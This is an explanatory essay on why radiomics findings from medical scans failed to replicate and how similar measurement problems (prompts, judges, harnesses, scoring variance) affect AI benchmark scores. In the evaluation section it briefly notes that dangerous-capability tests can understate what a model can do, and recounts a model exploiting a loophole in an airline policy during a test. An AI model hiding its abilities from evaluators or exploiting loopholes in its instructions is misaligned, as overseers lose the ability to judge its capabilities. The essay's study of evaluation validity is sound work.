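# Why radiomics findings failed to replicate, and which of the same failures occur in AI evaluation

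## How a radiomics study and an AI evaluation each produce a number

In radiomics, researchers compute hundreds of numbers from the part of an ordinary medical scan that shows a tumour or an organ, then use those numbers to predict, for example, whether a tumour is malignant or how long a patient will live. Cancer researchers took up the method in 2012 and have published thousands of studies since, but hardly any of this work has reached patients. An AI evaluation similarly reduces a model's behaviour to a score, which developers and governments use to judge whether the model is capable or safe. If radiomics failed because of how it produces its numbers, AI scores may have the same weaknesses, and checking this requires knowing how each number is produced.

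### From a scan to a prediction

An imaginary patient, Anna, has lung cancer and is about to have surgery. Her hospital takes a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image built from thin slices. The image is made up of small blocks called voxels, each with a number for how strongly the tissue at that spot absorbs X-rays. That number depends on Anna's body, but also on the make of the scanner, the thickness of the slices and the software that reconstructs the image.

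Next a radiologist outlines the tumour on every slice, or corrects an outline that a program has proposed, which is called segmentation. Later calculations use only the voxels inside the outline, so an outline two millimetres too wide includes healthy lung.

The analyst then preprocesses the image by resampling it so that all voxels are cubes of one size and sorting the grey values into bins. With bins 25 units wide, the values 31 and 44 fall into the same bin and become the same grey level. Widening the bins removes noise but also erases real detail, and no general rule determines the best width.

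Software then computes the radiomic features, each by a fixed formula. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, divide them into four families. Intensity features, such as the mean, describe the grey values without regard to where they lie. Shape features include the tumour's volume and its closeness to a sphere. Texture features describe how the grey levels are arranged in space. One of them, contrast, has the formula

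Σ (i − j)² P(i, j)

where P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring voxel pairs that have grey levels i and j. Two strips of four voxels show what it adds. The strips 1, 1, 4, 4 and 1, 4, 1, 4 have the same mean, 2.5. In the first strip only one of the three neighbouring pairs differs, so the contrast is 9 × 1/3 = 3. In the second all three pairs differ and the contrast is 9. For the fourth family, the program passes the image through filters that bring out edges or separate fine patterns from coarse ones, and computes features again on each filtered copy. The list can in this way grow to a thousand or more.

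The researchers have put, say, 150 earlier patients through the same steps and know each one's outcome. With a thousand features and 150 patients, some features will match the outcome by chance, so the analyst has to shorten the list. Neha and Shukla describe several ways to do this. The analyst can rank features individually by their statistical link with the outcome, or try out subsets and keep the one that predicts best. The fitting procedure can also select the features. LASSO, for example, penalises large weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The few features that remain, combined in a model, form a signature.

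Suppose the signature keeps two features, volume V in cubic centimetres and contrast C. The fitted model computes s = −2 + 0.03V + 0.1C and converts s into the probability that the cancer will return within two years, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Anna's tumour has a volume of 30 and a contrast of 8, so her s is −0.3 and her predicted risk is 43%.

Whether 43% means anything depends on validation, which tests the model on patients whose data the researchers did not use to build it. The easier way is to hold back some patients from the same hospital. External validation is harder. It tests the finished model on patients from a hospital that had no part in building it, as Anna's hospital might do. The results can differ greatly. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026) cites a signature for where head-and-neck cancer returns. Its balanced accuracy (the share of patients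 classified correctly in each outcome group, averaged across the groups) was 84.5% in the original report and 70% in an independent set of patients. Adjusting the cut-off raised it only to 78%.

### What the AUC and the C-index count

Radiomics papers mostly report one of two numbers, and both count pairs of patients. Take Anna and four others:

| Patient | Predicted risk | What happened |
|---|---|---|
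| Anna | 0.43 | Cancer returned at 14 months |
| Ben | 0.70 | Cancer returned at 8 months |
| Carla | 0.55 | Cancer returned at 30 months |
| David | 0.30 | Free of cancer at 60 months |
| Eva | 0.20 | Free of cancer at 20 months, then moved away |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For return within two years, Anna and Ben are positive, and Carla and David are negative. Eva's outcome is unknown, so she is left out. Two positives and two negatives make four pairs. Ben scores above both Carla and David, and Anna scores above David but below Carla. The model therefore ranks three of the four pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

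The C-index is the counterpart for survival data, and it can include Eva. It is the share of comparable pairs that the model ranks in the right order, where a pair is comparable if it is known whose cancer returned first. Ben's cancer returned first, which gives four pairs, all ranked correctly. Anna's returned before Carla's and before the last known dates for David and Eva, which adds three pairs, one of them ranked wrongly. Carla and David form the eighth pair, which is ranked correctly. The other two pairs are not comparable, because Eva left before Carla's cancer returned and neither David nor Eva had a recurrence. The C-index is therefore 7/8, or about 0.88.

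The AUC and C-index depend only on the order in which the model ranks patients by risk. If the model halved every risk in the table, Anna's would fall from 43% to about 21%, but neither number would change. A doctor deciding on chemotherapy needs to know whether the outcome actually occurs in about 43% of patients given that risk. Statisticians call this property calibration, and few papers check it. Pozzi and colleagues cite a review of studies that used scans to predict whether a throat cancer carried HPV. Of those studies, 89% reported how well the model separated the two groups, and 5% reported calibration.

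### Repeatability, reproducibility, replication and validity

A good AUC in one study can fail to hold up in several ways. If Anna is scanned twice in one afternoon on the same scanner, with the same settings, and her tumour's contrast is 8 both times, the feature is repeatable. If it is still 8 on another hospital's scanner, or after a second radiologist has drawn the outline, it is reproducible. Both terms describe a measurement. A finding replicates when another team collects new patients and again finds that high contrast goes with early recurrence. External validation is narrower than replication because the team must use the finished model, including its weights, without refitting it.

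Authors define these terms differently. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos, 2022) treats repeatability, replicability and reproducibility as synonyms and instead distinguishes kinds of reproducibility, from rerunning the same code on the same data to confirming a result in patients from different hospitals. It also gives a hypothetical example of a problem that none of these checks would catch. Many studies have found that the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller on average in people with Alzheimer's disease. If someone discovered that these patients' scans always contain a flaw that distorts the volume estimate, the finding would have replicated many times and would still not be knowledge. It would lack construct validity, meaning that the test would not measure what it is supposed to measure. There is a similar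 doubt about the best-known radiomic signature.

### The promise of radiomics and its record

Radiomics starts from the premise that a scan may hold information about a tumour's biology that the eye cannot see but a computer could extract. Hospitals already scan cancer patients, so this would add almost no burden for the patient, whereas a biopsy is invasive. Horvat, Papanikolaou and Koh (2024) describe this premise in *Radiomics Beyond the Hype* and list possible uses from early detection to the choice of treatment and follow-up. They think some of these uses are much harder than others. To link a texture in an image to a gene or a molecule, researchers have to cross several orders of magnitude in size, with noise at each, and no signature for gene expression had become a clinical tool when they wrote.

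The literature still grew fast. In May 2026, Pozzi and colleagues found about 19,000 records for "radiomics" in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, roughly two-thirds of them from 2023 or later. But when Horvat and colleagues reviewed the cancer studies, fewer than 20 had used data from clinical trials, and none had used a signature prospectively to support doctors' decisions. *The translational chasm in machine learning for triple-negative breast cancer*, which covers deep learning as well as radiomics, reports a similar imbalance: 394 studies that developed a model, 24 that validated one retrospectively and 9 registered trials.

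Pinto dos Santos, Dietzel and Baessler described a gap between publications and practice in *A decade of radiomics research* and warned of a reproducibility crisis. Researchers have since published quality scores and reporting standards, but the gap remains.

Few radiomics tools have reached the market. In July 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised QuantX, a program that gives radiologists a second opinion on breast MRI and, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, calculates its score from radiomic features. FDA's *QuantX (B80711)* (2020) lists it as in commercial distribution, but this does not show that hospitals routinely use it. A newer program, TumorSight Risk, uses MRI, pathology and clinical data to estimate whether breast cancer will return. The FDA cleared it in October 2026. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) reports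 a validation on 2,138 patients from several centres, in which 95.5% of the low-risk group and 89.6% of the high-risk group were alive without recurrence after five years. The difference remained after adjustment for clinical factors. This is far better evidence than most radiomic signatures have, but the public description of the method, "spatial AI modeling", does not make clear whether the program relies on fixed-formula features.

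Some of the gap has causes other than bad evidence. In the preprint of their review, *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026), Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that bringing any imaging biomarker into use is slow and expensive, that regulators are still settling their rules and that privacy law limits the sharing of scans. They add that for some diseases, radiomics may have little to offer beyond what doctors already know. Payment is another obstacle. *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind*, in Radiology Business, reports that only a handful of cleared imaging tools have the billing codes that can lead to reimbursement.

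But developers of other imaging AI face the same regulators and the same missing codes, and the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled radiology devices by the end of 2025. Deep-learning programs, which derive their own features from images instead of applying fixed formulas, are routinely used to find and measure abnormalities. Pozzi and colleagues note that the comparison is not quite fair, because most radiomic signatures try to predict the course of a disease, which is a different task with a different route to approval. Even so, they mainly blame a lack of evidence. Before a signature changes treatment, they would want external validation, calibration, an analysis plan fixed in advance, a comparison with the predictors doctors already use and proof that it improves decisions, followed by a prospective trial. The preprint cites two samples of radiomics papers in which 81% and 79%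 had no external validation. Regulation and cost cannot explain those figures, because researchers would test a signature on another hospital's patients long before applying to the FDA.

### From test items to a claim about a model

An AI evaluation starts with a set of items, each a single question or task. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, each item is a problem that someone reported in a public software project, and the model has to fix the code. The model receives the item in a prompt, along with instructions and sometimes examples. Software called a harness gives the model tools, returns the results of each action to it, enforces limits on time or steps, and extracts the final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent, a model that acts through tools, means evaluating the model and the harness together.

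A language model's output is partly random, so the model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run several attempts and must decide how to score them. Suppose a model solves an item in 75% of attempts and gets three independent tries. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or 42%. Anthropic recommends the first measure for tools where one success is enough and the second where users need the same quality every time. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 98% will think much better of the model than one who sees only the 42%.

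The next step is grading. For SWE-bench Verified, a program runs the project's own tests, and a repair passes only if it fixes what was broken and breaks nothing else. Essays, advice and research reports have no such test, so evaluators use human graders or a judge, which is a second model that marks answers against written criteria. Even a strict rule can reject a good solution. In a flight-booking test that Anthropic describes, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

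The score is the average over all items. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose from 40% to more than 80% in a single year. A score describes performance on particular items under a particular harness, but people usually draw a wider claim from it, such as that the model can do a programmer's work or that it cannot help an attacker break into a network. In radiomics the convenient error is an inflated AUC, which makes the signature look better, whereas in a test for dangerous abilities it is a score that is too low. A clumsy prompt that hides what the model can do makes it look safer. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises against rigidly identical prompts when the aim is to find the limit of a model's ability. This guide for outside evaluators, from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,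 also warns that automatic grading draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and so towards a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one they care about.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, reported that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge. It concerned a draft guide open for comment until March 2026.

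### The two procedures side by side

| | Radiomics study | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the test | Patients | Items |
| Instrument | Scanner and its settings | Harness and prompt |
| Source of judgement | Reader who outlines the tumour | Judge that grades the answers |
| Alternatives tried | Features and models | Prompts and configurations |
| Number reported | AUC or C-index | Share of items solved |
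| Claim | The signature predicts the disease | The model is capable, or safe |

Each row of the table is a hypothesis that evidence could refute. If a harness acts like a scanner, a model's score should shift when only the harness changes. If judges act like readers, the score should also shift when the judge changes. If trying many configurations carries the same risk as trying many features, an evaluator's best result should be weaker on new items.

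One weakness of this comparison is that the AI model's counterpart changes between rows. In the row on patients and items, the model corresponds to the radiomics signature, which is being tested. In the row on scanner and harness, it corresponds to the tumour, which is being measured. A lesson about scanners could therefore apply to AI evaluation even if a lesson about the number of patients does not, or the other way round.

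## Radiomic features that change with the scanner, the outline and the software

Anna's predicted risk of 43% depends on a tumour contrast of 8. Suppose a second hospital scans her the next day on a machine that produces sharper images, and the same tumour now has a contrast of 18. The signature gives s = −2 + 0.03 × 30 + 0.1 × 18 = 0.7, and her risk becomes 67%, although nothing in her body has changed. Researchers can test whether real features change this much by measuring the same tumour, or the same object, twice and changing one thing in between.

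### The intraclass correlation

The most common measure in these experiments is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between patients:

ICC = variance between patients / total variance

The total also includes variation from measurement. An ICC of 1 means that none of the total variation comes from measurement, and an ICC near 0 means that nearly all of it does.

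Suppose the contrast on the first hospital's scanner is 4 for Eva, 6 for David, 8 for Anna, 10 for Carla and 12 for Ben. These values have a variance of 10. Repeat scans of the same patient on that machine have a variance of 0.5, so the ICC is 10/10.5, or 0.95. The second hospital's scanner adds 10 to every value. This gives a variance of 50 between the scanners and lowers the ICC across both to 10/(10 + 50 + 0.5), or 0.17. Either scanner alone still ranks the five patients correctly. But if the hospitals pool their patients, Eva measured on the second scanner (14) ranks above Ben measured on the first (12), so the feature no longer ranks patients reliably.

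The ICC also depends on how much the tumours in a study differ from one another. If the five tumours had been more alike, with a variance of 1, the same scatter of 0.5 would have given an ICC of 0.67. Some researchers use a related measure, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which also falls when two sets of measurements scatter or differ by a constant amount. Pfaehler, Zhovannik and colleagues (2021), in *A systematic review and quality of reporting checklist for repeatability and reproducibility*, found that the ICC cut-off for "excellent" stability ranged from 0.5 to 0.85 across studies, so a count of reproducible features is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off used.

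### Slice thickness, dose and reconstruction

A voxel's value is an average over all the tissue inside it, and a thicker slice makes a bigger voxel. In the previous section, the strips of voxels 1, 1, 4, 4 and 1, 4, 1, 4 had contrasts of 3 and 9. If the voxels are twice as long, each pair of neighbours merges into one. The first strip becomes 1, 4, and its contrast rises to 9. The second becomes 2.5, 2.5, and its contrast falls to 0. Both strips keep their length and their mean of 2.5, but the second now has the lower contrast. Averaging preserves totals but removes differences between neighbours, and texture features measure those differences. This is the main reason texture changes more than size or simple intensity.

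Meyer, Ronald and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility of CT Radiomic Features within the Same Patient*, tested how scan settings affect radiomic features in 78 people whose cancer had spread to the liver. They produced 28 versions of each patient's scan, with different doses, slice thicknesses and reconstruction settings, and computed 106 features for 151 tumours. Only 12 features (11%) were reproducible across all the settings, with an R² of at least 0.95. That is a strict standard, so some of the other 94 may have missed it narrowly. Slice thickness had the largest effect, with only 13 features meeting the standard when it alone changed.

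Other studies have found both smaller and larger effects. *Repeatability and reproducibility study of radiomic features on a phantom and human cohort* (Jha, Mithun and colleagues, 2021) compared 2 mm with 5 mm slices in lung cancer patients and found that 47% of 1,080 features had an ICC of at least 0.9. Pozzi and colleagues cite an experiment on a newer type of scanner in which no feature was robust to a change in slice thickness. Jha and colleagues also compared scans with and without an injected dye that brightens blood vessels and some tissues, and only 14% of features were reproducible. (Their abstract swaps the two effects.) The scans in that comparison also differed in X-ray tube current, so the dye may not be the only cause.

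Lowering the X-ray dose increases the random error, or noise, in each voxel's value. If this error has variance σ² and is independent from voxel to voxel, it adds a variance of only σ²/n to the mean of n voxels, because the errors largely cancel. It raises contrast, the average squared difference between neighbouring voxels, by 2σ², because the variances of the two errors add. For a tumour of 10,000 voxels with σ equal to one grey level, the mean typically shifts by 0.01 grey levels, while contrast rises by 2. Neighbouring voxels in a real CT image share some of their noise, so contrast rises less than this.

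The effect of CT dose on radiomic features depends on how low the dose goes. Bartholomeus, van Amsterdam and colleagues scanned patients with lung nodules at several doses. Only a small minority of features were robust, mostly those describing shape, according to the European Society of Radiology's summary, *Robustness of pulmonary nodule radiomic features on CT*. A simple linear formula based on the dose could correct many of the rest.

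Reconstruction turns the scanner's raw X-ray measurements into an image, using a filter called a kernel. A sharp kernel keeps fine detail and noise, and a smooth kernel suppresses both. In *Reproducibility of radiomics for deciphering tumor phenotype with imaging*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2016) studied lung cancer patients who had been scanned twice on the same day. They reconstructed every scan six ways, with three slice thicknesses and two kernels. Zhao's later review, *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* (2021), reports that most of the 89 features agreed between the two scans when the settings matched. When one image was sharp and the other smooth, many features, mostly texture features, disagreed even at the same slice thickness. Zhao also found that the share of lung cancer radiomics papers reporting both slice thickness and kernel rose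 from 10% in 2016 to 50% in 2020. Readers of the other half could not tell which kind of image the features came from.

### The same objects on five scanners

Scanning one patient on five systems is difficult, so Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a test object, called a phantom, in *Robustness of radiomics among photon-counting detector CT and dual-energy CT systems*. They filled a foam box with 28 materials, including sand, rice, cat litter, sponge and several kinds of wood. They scanned it on four dual-energy systems, which record X-rays at two energies, and on one photon-counting system, which registers individual X-ray photons. Each system scanned the box twice at each of three doses. The team kept the slice thickness and voxel size constant, copied one set of outlines onto every image and computed 93 features with one program, so differences in the features could not come from the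 patient, the person drawing the outlines or the software.

| What changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat scan) | 97.1% of features repeatable |
| Dose, on the same scanner | Mean ICC 0.945; 86.0% of features above 0.90 |
| Scanner, at the same dose | Mean ICC 0.157; no feature above 0.90 |

The 97.1% comes from a different statistic, the Bland–Altman analysis. As in the worked example, agreement was nearly perfect on one machine and almost absent across machines. Scanners from the same manufacturer did not necessarily agree better. A Siemens and a GE scanner agreed best, with a mean ICC of about 0.5, while the two Siemens scanners reached only about 0.1 with each other. The low agreement is more striking because the materials varied so much, which should raise the ICC.

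Ordinary hospital scanners may not disagree as badly. The five systems use very different technology, and Zhu and colleagues did not include a conventional single-energy scanner. They also caution that rice and cat litter are not tumours, and that a difference between diseases might be large enough to detect despite the disagreement. Jha and colleagues scanned a phantom on three conventional machines and found that 14% of features had good reproducibility across them, compared with 30% when only the protocol changed on one machine. *Reproducibility of radiomic features in CT images of NSCLC patients*, on lung cancer, found no significant effect of scanner or tube voltage, although a reconstruction setting did matter. A mean ICC of 0.157 is probably near the bad end of the range, but nobody can know where a given pair of hospitals falls without testing their scanners.

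Features are not guaranteed to be repeatable on one machine either. Zhao describes a comparison of 542 features in two collections of repeat scans, in which 446 features had a CCC above 0.85 in lung cancer but only 9 did in rectal cancer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the organ, because the lung patients held their breath for two scans within 15 minutes, while the rectal patients waited 5 to 19 days between scans, possibly with different settings. It does show that a feature found to be stable in one cancer needs to be tested again in another.

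### The outline

Anna's tumour has a volume of 30 cubic centimetres. If it is a sphere and a second radiologist draws the outline 2 mm further out, the measured volume rises by a third, to 40. Volume still usually has a high ICC, because tumours range from less than one cubic centimetre to several hundred, so an error of a third barely changes their order.

Texture features are more sensitive to the outline. On the CT scale, tumour tissue has a value of around 40 and lung around −800. With bins 25 units wide, a voxel of tumour and a neighbouring voxel of lung are about 34 grey levels apart, and the contrast formula squares that difference. If one neighbouring pair in a hundred crosses the border, the contrast rises by about 11, which is more than Anna's original value of 8. Real borders are more gradual, and many analysts delete implausible voxels before computing any features, both of which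 reduce the effect. The effect also varies between organs, because a tumour inside the liver has no such sharp change in value at its edge.

Pfaehler and colleagues report that most features withstood a change of outline in some studies of lung and oesophageal cancer, but were very sensitive to it in head and neck cancer. In some CT studies, how well a feature predicted the outcome depended on which clinician drew the outline. *Reliability as a Precondition for Trust* reports smaller effects. On CT, the median ICC under repeated outlining was 0.986 for shape features, 0.960 for intensity and 0.953 for texture. On MRI, intensity features had the highest median and shape features the lowest. The rule that texture features are the least stable therefore holds less well for changes of outline than for changes of scanner. Features are more stable when software proposes the outline, as Pfaehler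 and colleagues note, but the outline can still be consistently wrong, for example if the program always includes the same rim of healthy tissue.

The scanner generally affects radiomic features more than the outline does, but this depends on the feature. According to Pozzi and colleagues, a 2021 review of 481 studies by Xue, Yuan and colleagues found that image acquisition adds more variability than segmentation, particularly in MRI. *Radiomic feature reproducibility in contrast-enhanced CT of the pancreas* reports the same for the pancreas. In *Impact of Reconstruction Algorithms on CT Radiomic Features of Pulmonary Tumors*, however, differences between readers were the largest source of variation for 9 of 11 simpler features. The reconstruction method mattered more than the reader for texture features and did not affect size or shape.

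Researchers mostly test whether features survive a change in the outline. *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas*, a systematic review, covers 54 studies with manual or semi-automatic outlines. In 30 of them, readers redrew the outlines to see which features stayed stable. None tested a change in how the images were acquired. This is understandable, because redrawing an outline takes a reader's time, while a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. But a paper's claim that its features are reproducible often means only that two radiologists in one hospital would get similar values from the same image.

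### Binning, resampling and software

Some of the variation arises after the scan and the outline are finished. For example, halving the bin width roughly doubles every difference in grey level and so quadruples the contrast. Anna's contrast rises from 8 to 32, and her predicted risk rises from 43% to 89%. The mean of the original voxel values and the tumour's volume do not change. The choice of bin width does harm when a second team applies the published weights with a different width, but not within a study that uses the same width for every patient, because the analyst fits the model to whatever scale the bins produce.

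An analyst can divide each tumour's own range of values into a fixed number of bins instead of using bins of a fixed width. A single extreme voxel, such as one on a metal stent, then widens every bin and lowers the contrast of the whole tumour. *Finding Reproducible and Prognostic Radiomic Features* (Peoples, Hamghalam and colleagues, 2025) used 24 bins, and first removed voxels with values outside −50 to 350 to avoid this problem.

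In a typical CT scan, a voxel's neighbour in the same slice may be 0.7 mm away and its neighbour in the next slice 5 mm away. A texture feature treats both as neighbours, so what it measures depends on the voxel size. Resampling to equal cubes evens out these distances by estimating the values in between, but it cannot restore detail that a thick slice has averaged away. If the scan averages tissue values of 1, 4, 1, 4 in pairs, it records 2.5, 2.5, and no program can recover the original values from those two numbers.

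Peoples and colleagues tested how much extraction settings can reduce the effect of slice thickness on features. They reconstructed the scans of 81 patients with liver metastases at three slice thicknesses and extracted 93 features with eight combinations of settings. The best combination differed between the tumour and the surrounding liver, and from feature to feature. They cite earlier work in which resampling alone made only a small subset of features reproducible across slice thicknesses.

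Even with identical settings, two programs can compute different values for a feature of the same name. *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* (Whybra, Zwanenburg and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from the filters that bring out edges and patterns. One program may treat a filter size of 2 as millimetres and another as voxels, which are the same only if a voxel measures 1 millimetre. Or a programmer may swap two directions, so that the filter highlights edges that run the wrong way. Even a mean becomes unreliable when programs compute it from images they have filtered differently, whereas computing volume involves far fewer choices on which programs could differ.

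### What standardisation could fix

Software is the only one of these sources of variation that the field has largely controlled. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative brought together teams from many countries that write their own radiomics programs. In its first phase, published in 2020, the teams computed the same features from the same images, compared their answers and corrected their programs until most of them agreed. This produced definitions and reference values for 169 features. Anyone who writes a radiomics program can check it by running it on the test images and comparing its output with the reference values.

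Whybra and colleagues report the second phase, which did the same for filters. It ran from September 2020 to December 2022 and began with 15 teams. They agreed on eight types of filter and failed to agree on a ninth. For the final check, nine teams computed 486 features from CT, PET and MRI scans of 51 sarcoma patients, without seeing each other's results. For 458 of these features, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the ICC between teams was above 0.75. The organisers did tell teams about obvious configuration errors after they had submitted, so analysts without such help may do worse.

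All nine teams, however, started from the same images and outlines. Zhu and colleagues instead ran one widely used program, PyRadiomics, on images from five scanners, and the mean ICC was 0.157. A shared formula guarantees that two hospitals treat a given image in the same way, but it does not affect the detector, dose, kernel or slice thickness that produced the image.

### ComBat

If hospitals cannot make their images alike, analysts can try to correct the features afterwards. The most popular method is ComBat, which statisticians developed in 2007 for gene-expression measurements from different laboratory batches. It treats each scanner as a batch and assumes that a scanner changes a feature in two ways: it shifts all values by some amount, a, and stretches their spread by some factor, b. ComBat estimates both from the data and reverses them. If m is the feature's mean over all scanners,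 the corrected value is

(x − m − a)/b + m

In the worked example, the five patients average 8 on the first scanner and 18 on the second, so m is 13. The first scanner shifts values by −5 and the second by +5, and neither changes their spread. After correction, Anna's 8 and 18 both become 13. With few patients per scanner, the estimates of a and b are uncertain, so ComBat stabilizes them using the other features measured on that scanner.

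But ComBat does not normally have two scans of Anna to compare. It compares one group of patients from each hospital and assumes that the groups are alike. Suppose the second hospital treats more advanced cancers, whose contrast really is 4 higher, and its scanner adds another 6. ComBat finds a difference of 10 and removes all of it, including the part that reflects the disease. Analysts can enter variables such as cancer stage so that ComBat keeps the differences those variables explain, but only if the hospitals recorded them. Pfaehler and colleagues therefore advise using comparable patient groups, with similar shares of good and bad outcomes at each site. Otherwise a model can end up predicting from scanner differences. They also wanted large-scale validation, and in 2026 Pozzi and colleagues still called the correction incomplete and dependent on context.

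ComBat's shift and stretch also cannot undo a change of order. When thicker slices reversed the order of the strips 1, 1, 4, 4 and 1, 4, 1, 4, no single a and b could restore it. A hospital with a new scanner also has to collect a group of patients before ComBat can correct any of their scans. Analysts can also cause leakage by fitting ComBat before they split the data.

Meyer and colleagues avoided the problem of unlike patients because they had images of every tumour under every setting, so they could calculate directly how to convert a feature from one setting to a reference setting. They derived the conversions from 76 tumours, then tested on the other 75 whether tumours fell into the same groups whichever setting had produced the image. The agreement, measured as a correlation, was between 0.14 and 0.47 with all features uncorrected, and between 0.39 and 0.71 with only the reproducible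 features, corrected. Agreement improved, but the settings were still far from interchangeable. The approach also needs images of the same patients under both conditions, which are easy to get from two reconstructions of one scan but hard to get from two scanners.

### Whether to discard unstable features

Many analysts simply drop every feature whose ICC or CCC falls below a cut-off and build the signature from the rest. Demircioğlu (2025), in *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics*, argues that this can throw away useful information, because analysts apply the cut-off to each feature separately, while a model uses the features together.

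One of his examples is a tumour measured by its area on successive slices. Say the areas are 2, 5 and 3 on Monday, and 3, 5 and 2 on Tuesday because the patient lies slightly differently. Two of the three features have changed a great deal, and over many patients they would look unstable. Their sum, which gives the volume, is 10 on both days. A model that adds up all three areas still recovers the volume, but an analyst who first removes the unstable features keeps only the middle slice and can no longer calculate it.

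Demircioğlu then tested the idea on four public datasets of 70 to 238 patients each. He took one slice 3 mm above the centre of each tumour and one 3 mm below, computed 1,015 features on both, and called a feature reproducible if its CCC between the two slices passed a cut-off. For a range of cut-offs from 0.60 to 0.95, he trained models on all features, only the reproducible ones, and only the rest, over 100 random splits of the patients.

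The results varied by tumour type. For liver metastases, reproducible features gave the best models and non-reproducible features the worst, consistent with the usual advice. For desmoid tumours, a growth of connective tissue, the non-reproducible features predicted better than the reproducible ones, most clearly at a cut-off of about 0.75. Gastrointestinal stromal tumours showed a similar pattern up to a cut-off of about 0.92, although at that level the "non-reproducible" group includes features that most researchers would accept as stable. For fatty tumours, the non-reproducible features did worse at every cut-off, but removing them did not improve the results.

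So an unstable feature can carry information, and discarding it can lower accuracy. The experiment does not show that such features are safe to use across hospitals, because both slices came from the same scan and the test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients. When a patient lies differently, one slice gains what another loses, and the errors cancel in the sum. But if a new scanner adds 1 to every area, the errors add up and the sum rises by 3. Demircioğlu writes that it is unclear whether the results hold for external data. He cites one study that used outside data, in which Wennmann and colleagues estimated how far plasma cells had spread in patients with a blood disorder. The model restricted to reproducible features generalised best, but the model with all features still performed better.

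Other evidence does not settle whether selecting stable features improves prediction. Peoples and colleagues predicted survival in 197 patients after liver surgery. Their best model without a stability filter had a C-index of 0.630, and a model that pooled all extraction settings and then filtered at a CCC of 0.85 had 0.629. However, all the patients came from one centre, so a filter against differences between centres would have little effect. Zhao describes a study of lung cancer patients in which choosing features that stayed stable as the patient breathed improved survival prediction. Pfaehler and colleagues mention a PET study of head and neck cancer in which preprocessing strongly changed the features but left their prognostic power intact. A filter can also favour features that mostly repeat the tumour's volume, which Jha and colleagues found to be the most stable feature, with a median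 ICC of 0.99.

A more direct test of the whole signature would be to compute Anna's risk from scans on two different scanners and see whether it stays near 43%, even if individual features change. This requires patients scanned on both machines, and such data are scarce. Many stability studies rely on a public collection of repeat CT scans from 31 lung cancer patients, but each patient had both scans on the same scanner with the same protocol.

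## Benchmark scores that change with the prompt, the judge and the harness

AI evaluators can test the same model with two prompts, judges or harnesses if they can afford the computing, whereas few radiomics teams can scan the same patient on two machines. It should therefore be easier in AI to tell how much of a score comes from the model rather than the measurement. Several teams ran such tests in 2025 and 2026 and found that scores shift, sometimes by more than the gap between competing models, and that the main cause varies by type of benchmark.

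### One score as a sum of effects

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts a method that psychologists use to decide how many raters and how many questions a test needs. The result, which Messing calls total evaluation error, starts from a single graded answer:

score = overall average + item + prompt + judge + temperature + interactions + noise

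The item effect is negative for a hard question. The prompt effect depends on how the evaluator worded the instructions, and the judge effect on how lenient the judge is. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of each next word. An interaction is an effect specific to a combination of factors, as when a judge is lenient in general but severe about medical advice. Noise is the variation that remains when the evaluator changes nothing. Suppose the overall average is 80 out of 100. An answer to a hard question (−15), graded by a lenient judge (+3) that is severe about this type of answer (−6), with some noise (+2), scores 64.

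A benchmark score is the mean of many such numbers, and averaging shrinks an effect only if the evaluator varies its source. A thousand items include hard and easy ones, which largely cancel. But if one judge graded all thousand answers, its leniency is in every one of them and no amount of averaging over items removes it. Leaving out temperature and the smaller interactions, the variance of the mean is

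I/N + P/V + J/M + D/(N × M) + E/(N × V × M × R)

for N items, V prompts, M judges and R repeated runs. I, P and J are the variances of the item, prompt and judge effects. D is the variance that arises because judges disagree about particular items, and E is the noise.

Let I be 900, P 1, J 9, D 100 and E 400, so that judges typically differ by 3 points in leniency and prompts by 1 point. With 1,000 items and one prompt, one judge and one run, the variance is 0.9 + 1 + 9 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 11.4. Its square root, the standard error, is 3.4 points. The ordinary calculation uses only the spread of scores from item to item, which is 900 + 100 + 400 = 1,400. Dividing by 1,000 gives 1.4, and a standard error of 1.2 points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the mean, so the ordinary interval is far too narrow, and a bigger benchmark makes the problem worse:

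| Items | Ordinary standard error | Full standard error | How often the ordinary 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 18% |

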